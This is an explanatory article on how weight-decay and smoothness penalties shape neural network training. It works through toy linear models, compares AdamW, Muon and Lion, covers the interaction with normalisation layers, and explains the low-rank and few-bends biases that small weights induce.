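# Smoothness and Small-Weight Penalties in Neural Network Training

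## Main loss, auxiliary loss and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which scale the signals that pass from one layer of simple units to the next. Training is the search for good parameter values. The loss is a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and an optimiser lowers it step by step. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

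The main loss measures performance on the task. Engineers often add an auxiliary loss, or penalty, that does not depend on the correct answers. It may grow with the size of the weights, or with how sharply the outputs respond to small changes in the input. Small-weight penalties have been routine for decades, mostly to improve results on new data. Smoothness penalties have a more specific use, which is to make the network less sensitive to small alterations to its input. Both are of interest largely because the main loss alone rarely determines a single set of weights.

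### More solutions than the data can settle

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 and has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. An exact fit requires w1 + 2·w2 = 5. Infinitely many weight pairs satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3), and the main loss is zero for all of them. For the new input (1, 0), these three pairs predict 5, 1 and −1, and the training data gives no reason to prefer any of them.

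Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that the same counting holds for neural networks. When a network has more parameters (n) than training examples (d), the parameter settings with zero loss typically form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, because each example imposes one equation, which removes one dimension. In the toy case, 2 − 1 = 1, so the surface is a line. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions that units apply to their signals) and allows an arbitrarily small change to the data, which rules out exceptional cases. It does not establish that an exact fit exists, but Cooper showed separately that a feedforward network with a suitable activation function has one whenever its last hidden layer contains at least as many units as there are training examples.

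*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) still cites this theorem as a route to results on networks with smooth activations, though the theorem's setting is somewhat dated. Large language models usually see more words in pretraining than they have weights, so the count fits them better when they are later fine-tuned on a small dataset. Some of the freedom in choosing weights also has no effect on the function the network computes. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but leaves the function the same.

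Some of it does affect performance, though. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. Every run began from the same weights, so the seed affected only things like the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobook speech, the six runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest. Practitioners actually face this kind of tie, although it is looser than Cooper's because the runs match on familiar test speech and not on zero training loss.

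The importance of such ties seems to depend on model size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in random seed. The models' predictions diverged partway through training, then slowly became more similar again in larger models but not in smaller ones.

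### Inductive bias and the penalised objective

Inductive bias is whatever makes a neural network's training end at one solution when others fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's more general definition from 1980: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples.

The most direct way to supply such a basis is to write it into the objective:

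main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The penalty coefficient λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. A term that someone has deliberately added in this way is an explicit bias. For the toy model, with half the squared size of the weights as the auxiliary loss, training minimises

½(w1 + 2w2 − 5)² + (λ/2)(w1² + w2²)

At the minimum the slope with respect to each weight is zero:

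(w1 + 2w2 − 5) + λw1 = 0

2(w1 + 2w2 − 5) + λw2 = 0

Doubling the first line and subtracting the second gives w2 = 2w1 for any λ above zero. Putting that back into the first line gives (5 + λ)w1 = 5, and so

(w1, w2) = 5·(1, 2)/(5 + λ)

| λ | Weights | Prediction (target 5) | Main loss | Half the squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | (1, 2) | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | (0.98, 1.96) | 4.90 | 0.005 | 2.40 |
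| 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 4.17 | 0.35 | 1.74 |
| 5 | (0.5, 1) | 2.50 | 3.13 | 0.63 |

Any positive λ, however small, makes the weights point in the direction (1, 2). As λ goes to zero, they tend to (1, 2) itself, the smallest of all the exact fits. (Its squared size is 5, against 25 for (5, 0) and 10 for (−1, 3).) At λ = 0, all the exact fits are tied again. The penalty also worsens the fit, but gradually. For small λ, the prediction misses its target by roughly λ, so the main loss rises only as about λ²/2. At λ = 5, the model predicts 2.5 for its one training example, whose target is 5.

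The same algebra works for any linear model. If the inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the targets form a vector y, the weights are (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. This method is called ridge regression. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the general result that, as λ falls to zero, the ridge solution tends to the smallest of the weight vectors that fit the data best.

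### Bias that nobody added

Without the penalty, training still settles on a particular solution. In the toy problem, the slope of the main loss is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent starting at (0, 0) moves the weights along that direction and stops at (1, 2), the same point that the vanishing penalty picked out. If it starts at (3, 0), it stops at (3.4, 0.8). Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) state in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that when gradient descent fits a linear model exactly under a squared loss, it reaches the exact fit closest to its starting point, whatever the step size. This preference is called implicit bias. It comes from the optimiser and the architecture rather than from a term written into the loss.

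Different optimisers can favour different solutions. Adam, for years the default in deep learning, rescales each weight's step by the past size of that weight's gradients. A lemma in Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, implies that in the toy problem Adam increases both weights equally from (0, 0) and stops at (5/3, 5/3). This solution also fits the example exactly, but on the new input (1, 0) it predicts 1.67, while the gradient-descent solution predicts 1. Wilson and colleagues also construct a classification task on which gradient descent makes no errors on new data while Adam's error rate comes arbitrarily close to one half. The task is deliberately extreme, and their experiments on real data, in which Adam and its relatives gave worse test results, used networks that are now outdated.

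In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four network designs with three optimisers to forecast the volatility of US shares. In one experiment, the optimisers shared both their starting weights and the order of the data. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the predictions of models trained with different optimisers were still 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs of either optimiser. The gap between two models' predictions was 5–17% of the typical forecast error, but their error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it. Share volatility is a noisy target on which simple linear formulas do about as well as networks, so it is unusually easy for different models to reach similar errors. The team also tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a standard way to shrink weights during training) separately for each pairing of network and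 optimiser, so the comparison is between optimisers together with their settings.

Implicit and explicit bias can produce the same weights. If gradient descent on the toy problem stops halfway, at (0.5, 1), the weights are exactly those of the penalised solution with λ = 5. Every other stopping point on the path matches some other λ. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, turned this kind of match into a measuring method. At the minimum of a penalised objective, the slope of the penalty must cancel the slope of the main loss, so the main-loss slope left at the end of training can be used to estimate the penalty that would have produced the same weights. At (0.5, 1) the remaining slope is (−2.5, −5), which is −5 times the weights, so the estimate is λ = 5. They applied the method to deep networks and found that dropout, which randomly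 switches off units, acts like a squared-weight penalty that strengthens as the dropout rate increases.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) point to earlier work in which an added loss term could not easily reproduce the optimiser's effect, and they argue for designing optimisers with the desired kind of solution in mind. An explicit penalty does have a clear advantage in the linear case. When λ is above zero, the toy objective has a single minimum, so gradient descent and Adam find the same solution if both reach it. Deep networks don't have this guarantee, and both the penalty and the optimiser's own bias influence the solution.

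### Soft and hard bias

A penalty is a soft bias because it discourages large weights without forbidding them, while a hard bias rules solutions out. In the toy problem, the penalty with λ = 5 and a hard constraint that w1² + w2² may not exceed 1.25 both give the weights (0.5, 1). If the target rises from 5 to 10, the penalised weights double to (1, 2), because keeping them small now produces a larger error while the penalty is unchanged, but the constrained weights stay at (0.5, 1).

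Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for soft inductive biases. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, have a hard bias because they apply the same small set of weights at every position, which all but forces them to treat a shifted object in the same way. A soft version would keep a fully general network and penalise both the connections that a convolutional network lacks and any differences between weights that it would share. Wilson's simpler illustration is a high-order polynomial with the penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is larger than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. The polynomial then fits a straight line to data that lie on one, but can still use the higher terms to fit wigglier data. In fits to three test functions at various sample sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty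 did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial.

Tests on neural networks give this view some support. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained a small transformer to distinguish two sources of particle jets, with and without a penalty (λ = 0.1) on changes in its output under a change of reference frame, which should not affect the answer. Accuracy was 94.2% without the penalty and 94.0% with it. When top-quark jets, which were absent from training, replaced one of the two classes, the probability of ranking a random pair of jets correctly was 0.42 without the penalty and 0.53 with it. The increase is encouraging, but 0.53 is barely better than random guessing, and each figure averages only three runs.

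Wilson calls hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. That may well be right for accuracy on new data. It is less convincing where someone needs a guarantee, because a hard limit holds for any data, while a penalty does not ensure that a limit holds.

### Penalties as means and as ends

People add auxiliary losses for different reasons, and the reason determines how to judge the result. In *Careful with that Scalpel*, Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024) distinguish penalties that serve only to improve test results from penalties that measure something desirable in itself. A squared-weight penalty is normally just a means to better performance on new data, since hardly anyone cares how large the final weights are. Their examples of ends are performance on a small specialist dataset and smoothness, which makes a network more robust and for which its owner may gladly accept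 a higher main loss. Hsieh and colleagues reserve the term "inductive bias" for penalties that are only means, though both kinds count under Mitchell's definition.

How one sets λ depends on whether the penalty is a means or an end. If it is a means, one can try several values and keep the one that gives the best result on held-out data. If it is an end, no single score is enough to choose λ, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for smoothness. Another option is to minimise the auxiliary loss only among the minimisers of the main loss. In the toy problem, letting λ tend to zero achieves this, and Hsieh and colleagues developed a gradient-projection method with that priority in mind. The formula alone does not show whether a penalty is a means or an end. In one of their experiments, on an image classifier, small weights are the goal.

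### Measuring size and smoothness

A layer's weights form a matrix. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The usual small-weight penalty is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of all the layers' weight matrices.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and equals its largest singular value. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 4). It stretches no vector more than fourfold, so its spectral norm is 4, while its Frobenius norm is 5. The diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm but a spectral norm of 5. A penalty on squared weights is therefore the same for both matrices. However, the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so keeping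 the weights small also limits how much the matrix can stretch a vector.

The Lipschitz constant of a function, whether straight or curved, is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. For x² with inputs between 0 and 3, going from 0 to 3 changes the output by 9, a ratio of 3, while going from 2.9 to 3 changes it by 0.59, a ratio of 5.9. The ratio approaches 6 as both inputs approach 3 but never exceeds it, so K = 6. The constant depends only on where the function is steepest, so a function that is nearly flat almost everywhere can still have a large one.

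If changes are measured by Euclidean length, K for a linear map is its spectral norm. In the toy model, this is the length of the weight vector, which is √5 (about 2.24) for the fit (1, 2) and 5 for the fit (5, 0). The smallest exact fit is therefore also the smoothest. This holds for models with a single linear output but not for linear maps in general, as the two diagonal matrices above show.

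## How weight penalties act during training

A squared-weight penalty affects training only through its slope, which the optimiser adds to the slope of the main loss at every step. Let θ stand for all the weights, L for the main loss, ∇L for its slope, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. The slope of (λ/2)‖θ‖² with respect to any weight is λ times that weight, so one step of gradient descent on the penalised objective is

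new θ = θ − η(∇L + λθ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

new θ = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L

The step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, which is called weight decay, and then applies the usual update for the main loss. In the toy model, the weights (1, 2) fit the training example exactly, so ∇L is zero there. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the next step shrinks them to (0.9, 1.8). This lowers the prediction from 5 to 4.5, so the gradient of the main loss begins to push the weights back up. The two effects balance at (0.83, 1.67), the penalised solution for λ = 1.

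In large networks the shrinkage per step is tiny, but it compounds. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the penalty shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, so a weight that gets no gradient from the main loss halves in about 6,900 steps.

In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) trace weight decay to a 1988 rule that multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step, regardless of the learning rate η. Under gradient descent, this rule is equivalent to a penalty with coefficient λ/η, so if the learning rate changes, the coefficient must change too to keep the same decay.

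### Adam and AdamW

The equivalence does not hold under Adam. If the penalty is part of the objective, Adam divides its gradient, like that of the main loss, by the typical size of each weight's past gradients. Suppose two weights both equal 1, the penalty coefficient λ is 0.01, and the weights' typical gradients are 10 and 1. The penalty moves the first weight towards zero by about η × 0.01/10 = 0.001η per step and the second by 0.01η, so the second shrinks ten times faster. If a weight has no effect on the main loss, the penalty supplies its whole gradient. Adam then divides λθ by its own size, so λ cancels and the weight moves towards zero by about η per step.

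Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of penalty coefficient reproduces weight decay under an optimiser that rescales different weights by different amounts. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately:

new θ = (1 − ηλ)θ − η·m/√v

Here m is a running average of the main loss's gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction. Practitioners call this decoupled weight decay. The formula follows PyTorch, a deep-learning library. The original version does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so the same λ can produce very different amounts of shrinkage in different software.

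In tests on small images, networks trained with AdamW had an error rate about 15% lower, in relative terms, than networks trained with Adam and a weight penalty. Those networks are long out of date, but AdamW became the usual optimiser for large models.

AdamW's objective is less clear. If the divisors √v were fixed numbers sᵢ, AdamW would minimise the main loss plus the penalty (λ/2)Σsᵢθᵢ², which is heavier on weights with large gradients. In practice the divisors change at every step, so this formula is only a rough guide.

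### Lion, Muon and the 1/λ limit

In two newer optimisers, Lion and Muon, the size of each step doesn't depend on the size of the gradients. Lion moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount η, according to the sign of its averaged gradient. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It takes the matrix of averaged gradients, sets all of its non-zero singular values to 1 and multiplies the result by η, so the step has spectral norm η. Muon matters more in practice because developers of large models have increasingly adopted it in place of AdamW since 2025, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026).

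Fixed-size steps turn decay into a limit, which Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, derive from a simple balance. Let w be the spectral norm of a weight matrix. Decay multiplies w by 1 − λη. The step can then add at most η, because the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. The norm can grow no further once

w = w(1 − λη) + η

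which simplifies to λη·w = η, and so to w = 1/λ. The learning rate cancels. With λ = 0.1, the spectral norm can be at most 10.

A matrix that starts above the limit moves towards it. At a norm of 20 with η = 0.01, the next norm is at most 20 × 0.999 + 0.01 = 19.99. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that the excess shrinks exponentially and that the weights stay within the limit once they reach it. They also proved that, with suitably decreasing learning rates, Muon converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the main loss subject to this limit. For Lion, the same balance applies to each weight separately, so the limit of 1/λ is on the largest entry. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that the weights stay within that limit if they start there.

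Gradient descent has no such ceiling, because its steps grow with the slope. The difference is easy to see with a single weight and the main loss ½(w − c)², which is lowest at w = c. With λ = 0.1, gradient descent settles at c/1.1, while Muon settles at c or at 10, whichever is smaller:

| c | Gradient descent with decay | Muon with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.27 | 8 |
| 20 | 18.18 | 10 |
| 100 | 90.91 | 10 |

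The same weight decay term acts differently under gradient descent and Muon. Under gradient descent, it is a soft bias that slightly reduces accuracy everywhere. Under Muon, it has no effect on the final solution until the weights reach the size limit it sets, and then it acts as a hard constraint.

The limit of 10 applies to plain Muon. Developers commonly multiply Muon's step for an m × n matrix by 0.2√max(m, n) so that they can use the same learning rate as for AdamW. This multiplies the limit by the same factor, so at λ = 0.1 the limit for a matrix whose longer side is 4,096 is 128. Before this scaling, the singular values of Muon's step are also only approximately 1. To make the limit hold exactly, Newhouse and colleagues had to choose an approximation that never exceeds 1.

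AdamW has no comparable guarantee. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a "cautious" decay that shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's step also moves it towards zero. They report that the analysis for Lion suggests the same entry-by-entry limit for AdamW, but say they could not prove convergence. The argument for Muon does not apply to AdamW either, because AdamW does not control the spectral norm of its steps.

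### Weights before a normalisation layer

In many networks, however, shrinking a layer's weights by a common factor does not change the function, because a normalisation layer follows them. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean of the signals it receives and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation calculates these over a batch of examples, and layer normalisation over the units of one layer. For example, the signals 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the weights changes the signals to 2, 4 and 6, which the layer also converts to −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

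van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence for the penalty. Training can lower it as far as it likes by scaling the weights down, and the function stays exactly the same. The value of λ then has no influence on which functions are best. Anyone who uses small weights as a route to smooth outputs gets nothing from the penalty on these layers, since a small norm there reveals nothing about how strongly the output responds to the input.

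The penalty still affects training, even though the function depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, because a given change to a weight is now a smaller share of the total. The step is then half as long and the vector twice as long, so the step turns the vector only a quarter as far. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², and weight decay raises it by keeping the weights small.

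Lengthening the weight vector does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along the vector, and every gradient step is at right angles to it. A step of 0.1 from a vector of length 1 therefore gives a length of √1.01, or about 1.005, by Pythagoras' theorem. Without decay, repeated steps lengthen the weights without limit, and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the shrinkage from decay eventually balances this growth.

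Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated where the balance lies for several optimisers. Consider a unit with C incoming weights under AdamW. If noise dominates the gradients, each one adds about η²C to the squared length of the weight vector, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Setting the two equal gives

‖w‖ = √(ηC/2λ)

The angle the vector turns at each step also settles, at a value proportional to √(ηλ). With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and the usual momentum setting of 0.9, this angle is about 0.19 degrees. Quadrupling λ halves the vector's length and doubles the angle.

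This gives a second explanation for AdamW's advantage over Adam with a penalty. Under AdamW, the speed at which a layer's weights turn does not depend on the size of the gradients, so all layers turn at a similar speed. Under Adam with a penalty, larger or smaller gradients change that speed, and Kosson and colleagues measured a roughly 30-fold spread in speed between the layers of an image classifier. AdamW was about half a percentage point more accurate, and forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds roughly closed the gap.

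They also tested whether small weights were needed at all. A modified AdamW held the length of every weight vector constant and turned it by the angle that decay would have produced:

| Network and data | AdamW with decay | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, controlled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 images (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet (accuracy) | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.5%, after light tuning |
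| GPT-2 (124M), OpenWebText (loss, lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| GPT-2 (124M), Wikitext (perplexity, lower is better) | 19.6 | unstable | 19.0 |

Controlling the angle was enough to get the benefits of decay. In a translation task, removing decay made no difference because λ had been too low for the weights to reach equilibrium during the run.

Standard transformers, the architecture behind language models, are an intermediate case because they do not place a normalisation layer directly after every weight matrix. The scale of some matrices therefore affects the function the network computes. Even so, Kosson and colleagues found that the measured angles were often close to the predicted ones.

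### Stability in two senses

These networks were small. Later work has built on the first prominent study to extend the question to language models. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) concluded that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning that its benefit does not come from restricting which functions the network can fit. In the paper's image experiments, runs with the same λ but different learning rates ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, so the size of the weights could not explain the difference.

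Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only about once, so they have little chance to overfit. In this setting, D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay was equivalent to a change in the effective learning rate and that it lowered the training loss. A higher effective rate speeds up progress but leaves more noise in the weights, and this noise is removed when the learning rate is lowered later in training, as is usual. That would explain an earlier observation that the benefit of weight decay appears only in about the last fifth of a run. Weight decay also kept training stable in bfloat16, a compact number format with two or three significant digits. The unstable GPT-2 run in the table fits this finding.

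"Stable" here means the run does not diverge. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) examined a narrower sense based on sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Along a direction with curvature S, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, the step overshoots so far that the distance grows. In practice, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a state researchers call the edge of stability.

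Saether and colleagues trained small networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 with a weight penalty. In a plain fully connected network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness of the main loss levelled off at about 80, rather than the expected 2/η − λ = 99.98. The expected value subtracts λ because the penalty adds λ to every curvature. In convolutional networks, the penalty hardly changed the level but made the oscillations around it die away faster. It delayed the rise in sharpness in both kinds of network.

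Their explanation is that decay pulls the weights towards zero, which in the fully connected network also happens to lead to flatter regions of the loss. When the pull is strong enough to cancel training's tendency to increase sharpness, sharpness stops rising early. Yet the loss still went up and down from step to step, as it does at the edge of stability, so lower sharpness did not make training steady. The experiments provide little direct evidence about large models, since the networks were small and the fully connected ones used the whole training set at every step. They are evidence against the common claim that decay stabilises training by keeping curvature at a safe level.

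### How much decay large models need

If weight decay mainly adjusts the effective learning rate, there is no obvious reason to keep it constant. Developers normally lower the learning rate over a run, and Apte found that under constant decay the weights of a Muon-trained model then shrink by about 60% from their peak. The remedy is to multiply the decay coefficient by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, each step removes a hundredth of the fraction of the weights that it removed at the peak, rather than the tenth it would remove under constant decay.

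Apte trained mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their weights for each token (word piece), at four sizes from 73 million to 932 million parameters. All runs used Muon with λ = 0.1 and about 600 tokens per active parameter. The scaled version reached the constant version's best validation loss in 22% fewer steps at the smallest size and 29% fewer at the largest. At the largest size, the final loss was 2.630 for the scaled version and 2.675 for the constant one. Apte also cites a frontier-scale model from Thinking Machines Lab that uses the same kind of scaling and whose weights stayed stable in size.

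The gain is large for such a small change to the code. However, because both versions used the same λ, the scaled runs also had less total decay. A lower constant λ might have closed part of the gap, but the comparison does not test this.

Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, object that the typical size of a weight at equilibrium is proportional to √(η/λ), so it depends on the optimiser's settings and not on the data. They call this "a harmful artifact". To correct it, they keep the decay but multiply each row and column of a weight matrix by a number that the network learns.

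To check the diagnosis, one experiment varied η/λ for a language model's output layer while holding ηλ fixed to keep the speed of learning the same. The size of the matrix followed the formula almost regardless of what the task required. The loss was worse at both extremes of η/λ without a multiplier, but stayed nearly flat with one. In runs of 200 billion tokens with a model of about 500 million parameters, the multipliers raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 30.80 to 32.01 with Adam and from 31.88 to 32.98 with Muon.

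Even the multipliers needed some decay. When two multipliers affect the output only through their product, one can grow while the other shrinks, and without decay this drift eventually caused runs to fail. A decay coefficient of 0.002 was enough to prevent it.

The studies differ on whether the size of the weights matters. Kosson and colleagues fixed it without hurting performance, while Velikanov and colleagues improved their models by letting it vary. The difference is probably due in part to which layers were involved. Weight size is irrelevant where normalisation follows directly, and Velikanov and colleagues saw its effect in an output layer and in blocks where normalisation does not follow directly. The method of Kosson and colleagues also allows a learned gain for each unit, which has much the same effect as a multiplier.

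Researchers also disagree about what determines the size of the weights. Velikanov and colleagues attribute it to a balance between noise and decay, for both Muon and Adam. Apte found that Muon's steps have a small but persistent tendency to point outwards, along the existing weights, and had to include this effect to predict the size correctly.

A lower pretraining loss may also be the wrong target. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger decay in pretraining can improve the fine-tuned model even when it makes the base model worse.

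Both of the 2026 improvements loosen the limit that constant decay places on the weights under Muon. Apte's scaling changes the limit from 1/λ to 1/λ times the ratio of the peak learning rate to the current one, so a limit of 10 rises to 100 once the learning rate has dropped to a tenth of its peak. With learned multipliers, the limit still applies to the stored matrix, but the network uses that matrix times the multipliers, which can be any size. Loosening the limit does not slow training, but it removes the one guarantee that ordinary decay provided, which is that the weights stay within a known bound.

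## Which solutions small weights favour

In the linear toy model, smaller weights mean a gentler slope. The effect of smaller weights is harder to interpret in networks with hidden units, because many different weight settings can produce the same function. Each function can instead be measured by how small the weights can be in a network that computes it. A squared-weight penalty favours functions for which this minimum is low.

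### Bends in a network with one input

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) calculated this minimum exactly in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* Their networks have one input, one output and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit adds this term to the output:

v · max(0, w·x + b)

Here w is the unit's input weight, v is its output weight, and b is its bias, a constant that shifts the point where the unit switches on. For positive w, the term is flat up to x = −b/w and then has slope w·v. Each unit therefore bends the function once, changing its slope by |w·v|.

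The key step in the calculation is a rescaling. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged, because max(0, c·z) equals c·max(0, z). It does change the squared weights. Take the unit 4·max(0, x − 1):

| c | w | b | v | Output at x = 3 | ½(w² + v²) | w·v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 8 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 1 | 8 | 8.5 | 4 |

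For a fixed product w·v, the penalty ½(w² + v²) is never less than |w·v|, because the difference between them is ½(|w| − |v|)², which is never negative. The penalty reaches this lower limit when the two weights are equal in size. At the minimum of the penalised objective, this is true of every unit, so the penalty on squares becomes a penalty on the sum of the |w·v|, which is the total change of slope over all the bends. This requires leaving the biases unpenalised, and Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising them would change the result substantially.

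For a smooth function, the total change of slope is the integral of the absolute second derivative, |f″(x)|. The full result is that half the squared size of the weights can be as low as

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

but no lower. The second term adds the slopes at the far left and far right, and it matters for functions that are steep overall but hardly bend. Three functions that pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) show both terms at work:

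| Function | Total bending | Sum of end slopes | Lowest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag with slopes 3, −1, 3, −1 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Straight line, x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat up to 0, then rising, max(0, x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three functions, the zigzag has by far the largest weight penalty. The function with a single bend has a smaller penalty than the straight line, which needs two ReLU units, and no function through these points has a smaller one. The line and the bent function agree on all the data, but at x = −1 the line predicts −1 and the bent function predicts 0.

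The penalty also does not distinguish one sharp bend from several gentle ones in the same direction that add up to the same change of slope. When Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions. The bias towards few and gentle bends therefore does not pick out a single function. One of the best solutions always consists of straight segments that meet only at data points, and a network with at least one more hidden unit than there are training examples can represent it.

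The slope at any point is the sum of w·v over the active units, so the penalty also limits how steep the function can be. In deeper networks the link between weight norms and Lipschitz bounds is looser.

### Several inputs

With two inputs, a ReLU unit creases the function along a line, and with more inputs, along a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the calculation to this case with the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans. The transform gives the function's total along every such line or plane. For d inputs, the weight penalty is roughly the total absolute size of the transform's (d + 1)th derivative as the plane moves, which reduces to the second derivative when d = 1.

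Sufficiently smooth functions have a finite weight penalty, but the required smoothness increases with the number of inputs. Halving the radius of a rounded bump of fixed height doubles its penalty, as it does with a single input. But a pyramid rising from flat ground has an infinite penalty in a network with one hidden layer, even though it has only a few bends. Each ReLU unit creates a crease that runs across the entire input space, so other units must cancel the part that extends past the end of the pyramid's edge.

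Ongie and colleagues also found a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with small weights, but that no network with one hidden layer can represent with bounded weights. The same penalty can therefore favour different functions at different depths. Savarese and colleagues saw no such difference when they refitted their ten points with two, three and four hidden layers, but that was one small example with a single input.

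### Low-rank matrices

When a network multiplies two weight matrices together, the balancing argument applies to whole matrices. The small-weight penalty then favours products of low rank, meaning those with few non-zero singular values. The output of a low-rank matrix depends on only a few directions in its input.

Transformers contain many such products. In an attention layer, the product of a key matrix and a query matrix determines how strongly one token draws on another, while the penalty acts on each matrix separately. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) proved in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that at any minimum of the penalised objective, half the combined squared size of the two matrices equals the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values and takes the place of |w·v|. They also proved that under an idealised form of gradient descent,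 the gap between these two quantities shrinks exponentially, so the bias takes effect well before training ends.

A squared penalty on a single matrix pulls each singular value s towards zero with a force of λs, which fades as s shrinks. A penalty on the sum of singular values pulls with force λ however small s is, so it can push the smallest ones all the way to zero. The simplest case is a linear network with standardised, uncorrelated inputs. If the best unpenalised fit has the singular values in the first row below, λ = 0.5 produces these results:

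| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One matrix: s/(1 + λ) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Product of two: s − λ, or 0 if that is negative | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The single matrix keeps rank 5, while the product drops to rank 3.

Adding factors strengthens this preference. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that store each weight x as a product of K numbers. The squared penalty on those numbers acts like a penalty on |x| raised to the power 2/K. If a total of 1 is split equally between two weights instead of held in one, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25 with K = 1, stays the same with K = 2, and rises from 1.5 to 1.89 with K = 3. In that last case, the penalty favours a few large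 weights over many small ones.

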